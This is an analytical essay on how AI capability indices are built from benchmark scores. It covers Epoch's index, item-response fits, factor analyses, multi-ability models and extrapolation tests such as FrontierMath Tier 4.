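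The two fits from 2025 agree well. Excluding the two models used for the conversion, 14 language models can be clearly matched between them, and the scores of 11 differ by less than a point. The other three, o1-mini, o4-mini and o3, score 1.4 to 2.1 points higher in Ho and colleagues' fit. Differences of this size can affect close rankings. For example, Grok 4 was 1.6 points ahead of o3 in the early index but level with it in Ho and colleagues' fit.

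By September 2026, o3 had risen almost 3 points from its early value and o1 had risen 2. Each early value is below that model's later 90% interval. The distance from o1-mini to o3 grew from 7.4 points to 10.4, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The intervals may still be accurate for what they cover, which is the scatter of scores around the fitted curves. They don't cover the possibility that Epoch will change the benchmarks or the way it combines scores.

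Epoch's early index had separate entries for different reasoning settings, whereas the current one has a single entry per language model, with its best score on each benchmark. In the early FrontierMath data, o4-mini scored 17% at its high setting and 19% at medium, so its merged score is 19%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3% without extended thinking and at two of its thinking settings, and 4% at the third. Its merged score is 4%, even though the difference is probably luck. With a slope of 0.16 per point, the step from 3% to 4% corresponds to almost 2 points of capability, although a score that low has little weight in the fit.

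Merging also has the advantage of combining results from different settings of one language model, which were often tested on different benchmarks. In the early index, GPT-5 at high reasoning scored higher than GPT-5 at medium on OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and on FrontierMath (27% against 25%), but its index value was lower (149.6 against 150.0). Other benchmarks must have caused this reversal, and they may not have been the same ones for both settings. Merging also changes the upper anchor of 150, which used to be the value for GPT-5 at medium reasoning and is now the value for its best scores at any setting.

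The list of benchmarks has also grown, from 39 in the early index to 59 now. Five of those that Ho and colleagues used are gone, including LiveBench and VideoMME, and newer versions have replaced the original WeirdML and Terminal-Bench. A difficulty estimate listed under an old benchmark name can therefore refer to new tasks. Epoch AI says it may also revisit the anchors as new language models and benchmarks arrive.

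Epoch's later switch to the Bayesian fit had a smaller effect on average. But with that switch Epoch also began entering perfect scores as 99.9%, and Tim H found that the index is sensitive to this choice.

Under the equation with noise of 0.1, the 99.9% that Epoch enters for a perfect score is most likely when the expected score is about 98.8%. If Epoch entered 99.99% instead, the most likely expected score would be 99.3%, and at a slope of 0.1 the implied capability would rise by about 5 points. Entering 99% would lower it by about 8 points. A language model's other scores reduce the effect, but least for the strongest language models, which have the most perfect scores and the fewest in the middle range.

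### Do difficulties hold for other language models?

Item response theory implies that a question's difficulty should not depend on who takes the test. If its equation is right, fitting it to two groups' answers will give the same difficulties apart from the choice of zero and unit, even if one group is much stronger. Test statisticians call this parameter invariance. They call it differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering the same question correctly.

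Slopes estimated for single questions held up poorly in the split-half test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Some of the loss they found is inevitable, because choosing the steepest questions also selects those whose slopes were overestimated by chance. Such errors average out over a whole benchmark, but a weakness that a group of language models has on all of the benchmark's questions does not.

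The early index allows a rough test for two mathematics benchmarks, because Epoch listed each language model's capability next to its score. The next table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve, by its log odds, to the scores of different groups of models while keeping the capabilities fixed. Each reasoning setting counts as one entry.

| Benchmark | Entries in the fit | Slope | Difficulty |
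|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | 19 with capability 132 to 137 | 0.30 | 137.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 26 with capability 137 to 145 | 0.28 | 137.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 12 from Anthropic, 136 to 142.5 | 0.42 | 138.9 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8 from OpenAI, 136 to 142.5 | 0.33 | 137.3 |
| FrontierMath | 21 with capability 138 to 145 | 0.22 | 152 |
| FrontierMath | The same 21 and four stronger ones | 0.16 | 156 |
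| FrontierMath | The 13 of these 25 from OpenAI | 0.12 | 158 |
| FrontierMath | The other 12 | 0.14 | 161 |

For OTIS Mock AIME, the weaker and stronger groups give the same difficulty and almost the same slope, even though the weaker group scored mostly below 50% and the stronger group mostly above. Someone who had only the weaker group's scores in early 2025 could have placed the halfway point correctly.

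The developer makes more of a difference. The Claude and OpenAI entries have the same average capability, about 139, but on OTIS Mock AIME the Claude entries averaged 50% and the OpenAI entries 61%. This makes the benchmark an estimated 1.6 points harder for Claude models. The true difference is probably larger, because a low score on the benchmark also lowered a Claude model's fitted capability.

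Epoch's staff page reports a similar result from May 2026, based on more benchmarks. Claude models did worse in mathematics and better in software engineering than their general index values implied. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The estimated relative difficulty of a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark therefore depends on how many Claude models are in the table and when Anthropic released them.

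The difficulty estimate for FrontierMath is far less stable. No entry scored above 27%, so every estimate extends the curve well beyond the data. Adding four stronger entries to the first 21 raises the estimated difficulty by more than 4 points. Estimates from smaller samples can be much less accurate. The curve through only GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini has its halfway point at 147. It predicts a score of about 75% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 150, but GPT-5 scored 25%.

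Revising the benchmark changes its estimated difficulty about as much as changing the choice of language models does. Applying Epoch's current correction for faulty problems to the 25 entries lowers the difficulty from 156 to 151. None of the capabilities changed in any of these refits, so checking them would not have revealed the instability in difficulty.

These numbers are only approximate. Epoch rounded the scores to whole percentages, which matters for a score as low as 3%. Epoch's fit also minimises errors in the scores instead of errors in the log odds, so it gives less weight to the lowest scores. The capability estimates came from a fit that assumed one curve per benchmark, which makes the groups somewhat more likely to agree than they would be with independent estimates. The differences between groups are therefore more credible, and the agreement on OTIS Mock AIME is less credible.

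FrontierMath is at least 12 points harder than OTIS Mock AIME in every fit to a larger group, so the order of these two benchmarks is not in doubt. The order of two very hard benchmarks is less certain, because an uncertainty of 10 points on each could easily reverse it. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified fit to Epoch's scores to place a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 at a capability of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. That margin applies to the capability of a language model that scores 50% and assumes the curve is known, so any uncertainty about the curve is additional.

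Adding people to the fit is a more extreme test of invariance than adding another developer's language models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human results to a larger version of Epoch's table. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and on VPCT, a test of intuitive physics, but close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many language models show the opposite pattern. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest GPQA subset, skilled non-experts scored 22%, experts in the subject 81% and the best language model 95%.

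No single order of difficulty can fit both people and language models. The Policy Lab therefore left eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, out of its version with one ability. If it had included them, the estimated difficulties would have depended on how many human results were in the table. Even without human results, the estimated difficulties of ARC-AGI and GPQA would shift if developers trained language models with strengths more like those of people and these models were added to the table, although the questions would be the same.

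## Evidence that language models differ in more than one ability

OTIS Mock AIME was not equally hard for Claude and OpenAI models of equal general capability, which would not happen if language models differed in only one ability. Several researchers have estimated how many abilities underlie a whole table of benchmark scores. Their answers range from one to four and depend heavily on which language models and benchmarks are in the table.

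### The early factor analyses

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain these correlations by a few unobserved abilities, called factors. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the two are linked. The method resembles principal component analysis, but it models only the variation that the tests share and treats the rest as specific to each test.

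Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models, including versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The scores covered 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests, and the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best result under a rule that weighs accuracy against simplicity, and together they accounted for 82% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of ordinary text.

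Their best evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. Language models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), so the two cannot be a single ability.

However, most of this evidence comes from a few language models. The two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, while the next best model scored 1.0. Those two account for 78% of the variation in the published reasoning scores. On the language modelling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.0 and accounts for more than half of the variation. The three-factor model also fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues also ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with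 small samples, and found nearly the same three groups of tasks. But it used the same 29 language models, so it couldn't show whether data from other models would produce the same groups.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people on mental tests. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people.

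The researchers had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and reading, but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. After looking at the data, they settled on a version with only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

The choice of tests probably made the general factor look stronger. Nine of the 12 were sets of questions from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among them correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with each other. None of the 12 required a language model to write a program, use a computer or interpret an image. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such a narrow selection may have inflated the result.

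The two studies conflict less than their numbers of factors suggest. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A general factor is another way to describe these correlations.

### Why the first component's share varies

The share of variation that one ability accounts for depends on how widely the language models in the table differ. Suppose that general strength varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each benchmark adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so general strength accounts for 225 out of 250, or 90%, of the variance. In a group where the standard deviation of general strength is only 5 points, it accounts for 25 out of 50, or 50%. The share is lower because the models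 in the second group are closer together in general strength, not because they have more abilities.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then removed each benchmark's linear trend over time, leaving only how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77%. Some of the apparent general ability was therefore a difference between older and newer models, but most of it remained after adjusting for release date.

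Krakauer also analysed scores on four benchmarks separately by period. The first component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% after that, when reasoning models arrived. The last period contains only four language models. Unrelated random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains at least 50% of the variance on average, so 64% is weak evidence about how many abilities these models have. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

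Another of Krakauer's results follows largely from arithmetic. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24, and took this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. But the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each language model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), are more informative.

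Krakauer interprets these pairs as reasoning and execution, but S-shaped curves could also partly explain them. For example, suppose three language models differ in only one ability, with capabilities of 0, 2 and 4, and are tested on two benchmarks of slope 1, an easy one with difficulty 1 and a hard one with difficulty 3.

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
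| 0 | 27% | 5% | 22 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 46 |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 22 |

The middle language model appears unusually good at the easy benchmark, although all three models differ in only one ability. Principal component analysis fits straight lines, so it needs a second component to describe the curved relationship between scores on easy and hard benchmarks. GSM8K and HumanEval divide from MATH and GPQA Diamond in the same way, since the first two were easier for most of the period. Converting scores to log odds before the analysis would remove this effect, except where floors and ceilings distort the curves.

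### Claude's strengths and weaknesses

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applied principal component analysis to Epoch's own table of scores, using benchmarks created since 2023 and language models with at least eight scores. It filled in each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar language models. The first component's largest weights were all positive, and it accounted for about half of the variation, well below the almost 80% that Ruan and colleagues found for base models on eight benchmarks. Epoch's table includes agentic tasks, visual tasks and advanced mathematics, so its language models had more ways to differ.

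The second component separates work as an agent from vision and mathematics. Its largest positive weights were for The Agent Company, a set of office tasks, and for OSUniverse and OSWorld, which test computer use. Its weights were negative for video questions, for a test of visual physics and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five language models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the article calls the component "Claudiness".

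The bend in the S-shaped curves does not explain this component well. Language models found both FrontierMath's hardest tier and The Agent Company difficult, but the first has a negative weight and the second a positive one. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also at opposite ends of the component, although Ho and colleagues estimate that their general capabilities differ by only 0.04 units, or about one point on the public index.

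The component is still small. Epoch AI compared it with components from random tables of the same shape and found it only borderline significant. The filled-in cells add some uncertainty because they copy patterns from elsewhere in the table, which may make the table look more regular than it is.

Scores on individual benchmarks also suggest that models differ in more than one ability. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with those expected if models differed in only one capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photo was taken, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. The evidence comes from two benchmarks that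 they chose because the one-capability model fit them poorly.

Epoch AI's subject indices measure the same differences in points. For mathematics or software engineering, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates capability using only the benchmarks in that subject. A language model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

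Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations. GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, with September values of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, and a general value of 166. On two hypothetical benchmarks, one in each subject, both with difficulty 164 and slope 0.1, the subject values predict scores of 65% in mathematics and 50% in software, while the general value predicts 55% on both.

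Smaller gaps need more caution. In September, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.1's software value three points above its general value of 164. Mantell and Stewart report that the general value was 166 by late October. That two-point revision is almost as large as the gap, though a revision to the whole scale could move both values together.

The subject indices can't show whether language models are improving faster in mathematics than in software. Suppose mathematical skill y grew twice as fast as general capability C, so that y = 2C. If performance on a mathematics benchmark depends on α(y − d), where α is the slope and d is the difficulty, that expression equals 2α(C − d/2). The general fit would therefore give the benchmark twice the slope and half the difficulty, and a mathematics index calculated from those numbers would rise only as fast as C. The indices can still show one developer's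 language models gaining on another's within a subject.

### A fit with four abilities

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had already added human results to Epoch's table, replaced the single capability with four abilities. For a language model with abilities A₁ to A₄ and a benchmark with guessing floor c, the fit has the form

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − b

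Each benchmark has its own threshold b and four positive weights. The equation adds the abilities, so a language model can make up for a weakness in one with strength in another. The Policy Lab also tried an equation in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the sampling program did not converge. A compromise between the two equations worked only under heavy constraints and predicted worse.

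Only about 6% of the cells in the table had scores, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and weights matched such sparse data equally well. When the Policy Lab ran the plain version several times, the runs ended with two different sets of abilities.

It therefore added two assumptions. One ranks some groups of people on every ability, so that experts in a subject, for example, are at least as good as skilled non-experts. The other expects each new release in a family of language models to improve on the last, by more if more time has passed. Scores can overrule this second assumption but not the first. With both in place, all ten runs found the same four abilities:

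| Ability | Benchmarks that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP chemistry and biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Work as an agent | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (school science), BoolQ |

Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups much lower on work as an agent than the other six did, and gave different positions to 18 older or smaller language models. The two solutions fit the scores about equally well. The strongest language models had the same positions in both, but the projected dates at which they would overtake various groups of people differed by months or years.

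The Policy Lab tested each fit's predictions by estimating the probability the fit would give to each score in the table without having used that score, then adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. A higher total means better predictions.

| Fit | Total relative to the final fit | Sets of abilities found by different runs |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | −1,000 ± 33 | 1 |
| Three abilities, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 | 2 |
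| Four abilities, no added assumptions | −107 ± 18 | 2 |
| Four abilities, human ranking only | −109 ± 17 | 2 |
| Four abilities, both assumptions | 0 | 1 |

Most of the gain over using a single ability appeared without the added assumptions. The assumptions mainly help to decide which four abilities to use, because the scores alone are too sparse to settle this.

However, the comparison exaggerates how badly one ability describes language models, because it includes the human results and the benchmarks that people find easy. The Policy Lab had removed these from its own one-ability index because a single ability could not account for them. Some of the gain of 1,000 must come from the human results, and a comparison on language models alone would show how much.

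The ability associated with older question-answering benchmarks is also doubtful. The eight benchmarks that depend on it most had no scores from language models released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them scored around 90%. Estimates of this ability for newer models therefore come mainly from the assumption that each release improves on the last. The ability may reflect when developers used these benchmarks as much as any skill the benchmarks share.

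### How the mix of language models changes difficulty

If language models have several abilities, a benchmark's difficulty on a single scale depends on how those abilities are related across models. Suppose a benchmark requires only skill y, and a language model scores 50% on it when y = 10. Suppose also that a capability index averages y with another skill, x. If x = y in all language models, a model with y = 10 has an index value of 10, so the benchmark's difficulty is 10.

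Developers then change their training, and new language models have y = x + 4. A model with y = 10 now has x = 6 and an index value of 8. A fit to these models gives the benchmark a difficulty of 8, although its questions have not changed.

The difficulty of a second benchmark, which requires x = 9, moves in the opposite direction. The next table gives both difficulties for different mixes of old and new language models, assuming that both benchmarks have slope 1 and that each mix has the same share of old and new models at every index value.

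| Language models in the score table | Difficulty of the benchmark that requires y = 10 | Difficulty of the benchmark that requires x = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All old (y = x) | 10 | 9 |
| 80% old, 20% new | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Half old, half new | 9 | 10 |
| All new (y = x + 4) | 8 | 11 |

The two benchmarks' order of difficulty reverses as new language models enter the table. Larger samples don't solve this. A fit to a thousand old language models and no new ones would give very precise difficulties of 10 and 9, and both would be wrong for the new ones.

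Predictions fail in the same way. A new language model with x = 7 and y = 11 has an index value of 9. A fit to the old language models predicts a score of 27% on the first benchmark, but the model's real skill gives it 73%.

Epoch's subject indices suggest how large the effect is in practice. Claude Fable 5.1's software value was three points above its general value, so a language model with the same profile would need a general capability of 164 to score 50% on a software benchmark with a difficulty of 167 on the general scale. A language model with GPT-6 Astra's profile, two points weaker in software than in general, would need 169. The benchmark's difficulty therefore differs by five points between two language models that were competing for the top of the index. Epoch AI notes that its method reflects how difficult tasks are for AI systems on average, and that average is over whichever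 language models are in the table.

A fit with two abilities would keep the first benchmark's requirement at y = 10 for both old and new language models. But forecasters using it to predict scores would have to forecast x and y separately, and they couldn't rely on the past relationship between the two if developers changed their priorities again.

### What one number can still do

Despite these objections, a single index is still useful for many purposes. Across 17 benchmarks in its database, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two benchmarks place language models. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs from different subjects. How language models rank on one benchmark therefore predicts how they rank on another almost as well across subjects as within a subject.

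Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that these correlations are higher when benchmarks cover many years with few scores, because language models released years apart differ on almost any task. One number is therefore enough to compare language models released several years apart. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 49 points above the original GPT-4 on the general index, while the subject gaps for recent language models are mostly between two and four points. When choosing between two current language models, however, those gaps can be larger than the difference in general capability.

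Estimating a single capability also takes less data than estimating several. Six scores are enough to estimate one capability fairly well, but barely enough to estimate four. In a sparse table, adding abilities can fit the known scores better but make predictions worse, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos found when they used more than two. The Policy Lab's results show that the right number of abilities depends on the table and on the fit's other assumptions.

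A dominant first component describes how language models differ, so tasks that all of them do badly hardly affect it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six language models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### General ability or a shared cause

Anything that raises many scores at once will produce high correlations between benchmarks, so these correlations can arise without a single ability inside the language models. Model size is one possible cause. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the parameter count correlated at 0.70 with the comprehension factor, 0.51 with the reasoning factor and 0.49 with the language modelling factor. With these figures, we can use a standard formula to estimate how strongly the factors would correlate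 among language models of the same size.

| Pair of factors | Correlation | Correlation at equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modelling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

Size could therefore account for half or more of the overlap between these factors. With 29 language models, the correlations that remain after accounting for size are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Size mattered less in Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, where parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, and most of the benefit of adding parameters came below about 10 billion.

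A larger language model's extra parameters might improve one process that all the tasks use, or they might make room for many unrelated skills. Size would be a cause of general ability in the first case and an alternative explanation for the scores in the second. Either change would raise every score, so a table of scores can't distinguish between them.

Training on tasks that resemble the tests is another shared cause of higher scores. It differs from leaking the answers because a developer can add thousands of exam-style questions to the training data without including any from the benchmark. If newer language models have had more of this training, their scores will rise together on all exam-style benchmarks, and the rise will appear as greater capability in a fitted index.

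Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested this directly in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) by giving older and newer language models the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them. Newer models had scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same compute, but that advantage largely disappeared after the additional training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the result. The experiment covered two benchmarks and gains at a fixed level of compute, so it doesn't show how much of the much larger gains from greater compute comes from training on relevant tasks.

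Practice of this kind would also change difficulty estimates. If only newer language models have practised, the benchmarks they practised for will seem easier relative to the others, as the first benchmark did when developers raised y.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement (skill acquired through training on similar material). The article on Claudiness makes a related distinction between a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately but improve many at once because customers want all of them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores.

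If a language model has a higher index value, it should also score higher on a task that no developer has worked on in the deep world, but it might score little or no higher in the contingent world. A curve fitted to familiar benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to new kinds of work in the contingent world. Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding did not make its language models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be better evidence, although such training could also improve performance on other tasks.

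The article suggests testing whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill that is absent from the training data follow the general component. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best language models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are.

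## Tests on stronger models and unfamiliar benchmarks

Cross-validation hides random cells of the score table and predicts them from the rest, so it rarely tests a fit on a stronger language model or a harder task than those used in the fit.

Benchmarks with only low scores look especially easy to predict in such a test. Suppose a benchmark has 20 scores, all between 0% and 8%, and the test hides two of them. A fit that predicts 4% for both is wrong by at most 4 percentage points, less than half the typical error that Ho and colleagues found across their whole table. The fit could pass equally well with an estimated benchmark difficulty of 160 or 220.

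In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 172 language models to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, and hid a random fifth of the individual answers. They then fitted one ability per language model and one difficulty per question, and used these to predict whether each hidden answer was correct. The predictions had an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

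Much of this accuracy came from knowing which questions were hard, and the average of the visible answers to each question already shows that. Truong and colleagues had also removed every question to which all the language models gave the same result, so the test could not include a question that all of them failed.

Ruan and colleagues set their fits a harder test by holding out the language models with the most training compute, so predicting their performance meant extrapolating beyond the data used for fitting.

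### Stronger language models on a task left out of the fit

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns of the University of Oxford ran a similar test on a much larger sample of 4,395 open language models from a public leaderboard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns used their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

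Kearns set one task aside and estimated five capabilities for every language model from the other 18. The next step used only the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task, to learn how that task depends on the five capabilities. The fit then had to predict the highest 20%, which came from about 880 language models. Kearns repeated this for each of the 19 tasks and compared three methods:

- Principal components, as in observational scaling laws, treat all the variation in a score as a sign of ability.
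- A "structured" fit gives each task its own error term, so that an odd answer format, for example, has less effect on the capability estimates. It also lets the size of a language model influence its capabilities.
- The third method predicts scores from the number of parameters alone.

The last method comes from David Owen, who found in 2024 that a logistic curve most accurately related a language model's scale to its benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that forecasts are especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

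Kearns corrected the scores for guessing and stretched both ends of the scale with a logarithm before measuring the errors. The next table gives mean squared errors on that stretched scale, so they are not in percentage points.

| Task set aside | Structured fit | Principal components | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.082 | 0.094 | 1.112 |
| Logical deduction | 0.096 | 0.103 | 1.326 |
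| Ruin names | 0.351 | 0.974 | 1.816 |
| Hyperbaton | 2.472 | 2.339 | 4.394 |
| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 7.084 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 25.289 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 1.156 | 1.473 | 3.561 |

On all 19 tasks, both methods that used scores on other tasks had smaller errors than predictions from model size alone. This is good evidence that a language model's results on familiar tasks help predict its results on a new one, even above the range of scores used for fitting.

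The structured fit's advantage over principal components is much less certain. Its error was smaller on 12 tasks and larger on 7, and Kearns found no significant difference between the average errors (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. A task-by-task comparison is more sensitive, but it still gives a p-value of about 0.18. One task, temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the gap between the averages. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured fit and 0.99 for principal components.

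All three methods did badly on Temporal sequences (working out when someone could have been somewhere), Web of lies (working out who is telling the truth) and Hyperbaton (choosing the right order of adjectives). On Web of lies, the structured fit's error was 0.48 for the language models used in fitting and ten times as large for the top scorers. But on 13 of the 19 tasks, its error was smaller for the top scorers than for the others, probably in part because the logarithm exaggerates differences between scores close to chance.

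One likely cause of the failures is that most language models were guessing on these tasks. Size accounts for only 12% of the variation in scores on Web of lies, the lowest share of any task. Temporal sequences depends mainly on a capability that is strong only in the largest language models. If most of the lower 80% of models were guessing, their scores would contain little information about which capabilities the task requires. The same problem arises when every language model scores near zero on a benchmark.

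Kearns's choice of test set may also have contributed. On a two-option task with 250 questions, a language model that guesses every answer typically scores about 3 percentage points above or below 50%. The highest 20% of scores can therefore include models that scored well by chance, which no fit could identify in advance.

In other respects the test was easier than a real forecast, because the capability estimates already included the top scorers' results on 18 related tasks in the same format. The 4,395 cases in the sample are also not all independent, because the leaderboard has many near-duplicates, which Ilić and Gignac also found in an earlier version. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, partly because its benchmarks did not cover the reasoning and agentic skills of newer language models.

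### The factor that tracks size

Kearns also found one dominant factor in the scores. In an ordinary factor analysis, it accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. The first principal component accounted for at least 73% of the variation in each of the 19 tests. Kearns considers the dominant factor a stand-in for model size. If so, it would be a poor basis for predicting the scores of language models that improve without getting larger.

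The evidence for this is mixed. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, so about half must have other causes. In the structured fit, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes this to including size, but a version that used the stretched scores without size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). Stretching the scores therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

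The prediction errors also suggest that the capabilities reflect more than model size. When parameter count was used to predict the missing task, the average error was two to three times as large as when the capabilities were used.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from near zero to 98%

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good test of extrapolation from scores near zero. It originally had 50 problems, two of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes them as exceptionally difficult and says the hardest FrontierMath problems take a researcher in the field several days.

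Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulty of Tier 4 from 2025 scores, but reported it only as a point on a chart. They concluded that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best language models. Epoch AI launched its public index without showing the difficulty estimates, which it planned to release later. There does not seem to be a published test that compares 2026 language models' scores on Tier 4 with the scores implied by a 2025 difficulty estimate.

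Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported that the best language model in July 2025 scored 6.3% and that most leading ones scored 0%. Later results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last column of the table applies Epoch's current error rate of 40% to the first version, assuming that no language model could get credit for a faulty problem.

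| Language model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Score on valid problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.1 | First | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | First | 6.3% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Pro | First | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | First | 31% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | Second | about 75% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Second | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second | 98% | 98% |

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which version of Tier 4 was used for GPT-6 Astra, but the model could not have scored 98% on a test with that many wrong answers in its key. OpenAI also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so Tier 4 was not the only benchmark to saturate. However, developers' announcements naturally feature the tests on which their language models did best.

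Part of the rise on Tier 4 came from correcting errors in the benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) counts 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all of FrontierMath, and suggests that the errors had mainly led to correct answers being marked wrong. On valid problems alone, the best score still rose from about 10% to 98% in just over a year.

Early access to the problems is an unlikely explanation for the rise, at least up to GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version, along with their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld (50%), though the withheld problems may have been easier.

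In the same run, the problems that earlier language models had solved were mostly easier for a stronger model too. Before the run, all language models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of these 13, but only 4 of the 35 that none had solved, or 4 of 16 valid ones if about 19 of the 35 were faulty. This supports the assumption that problems have a common order of difficulty, but it doesn't show how much harder one problem is than another.

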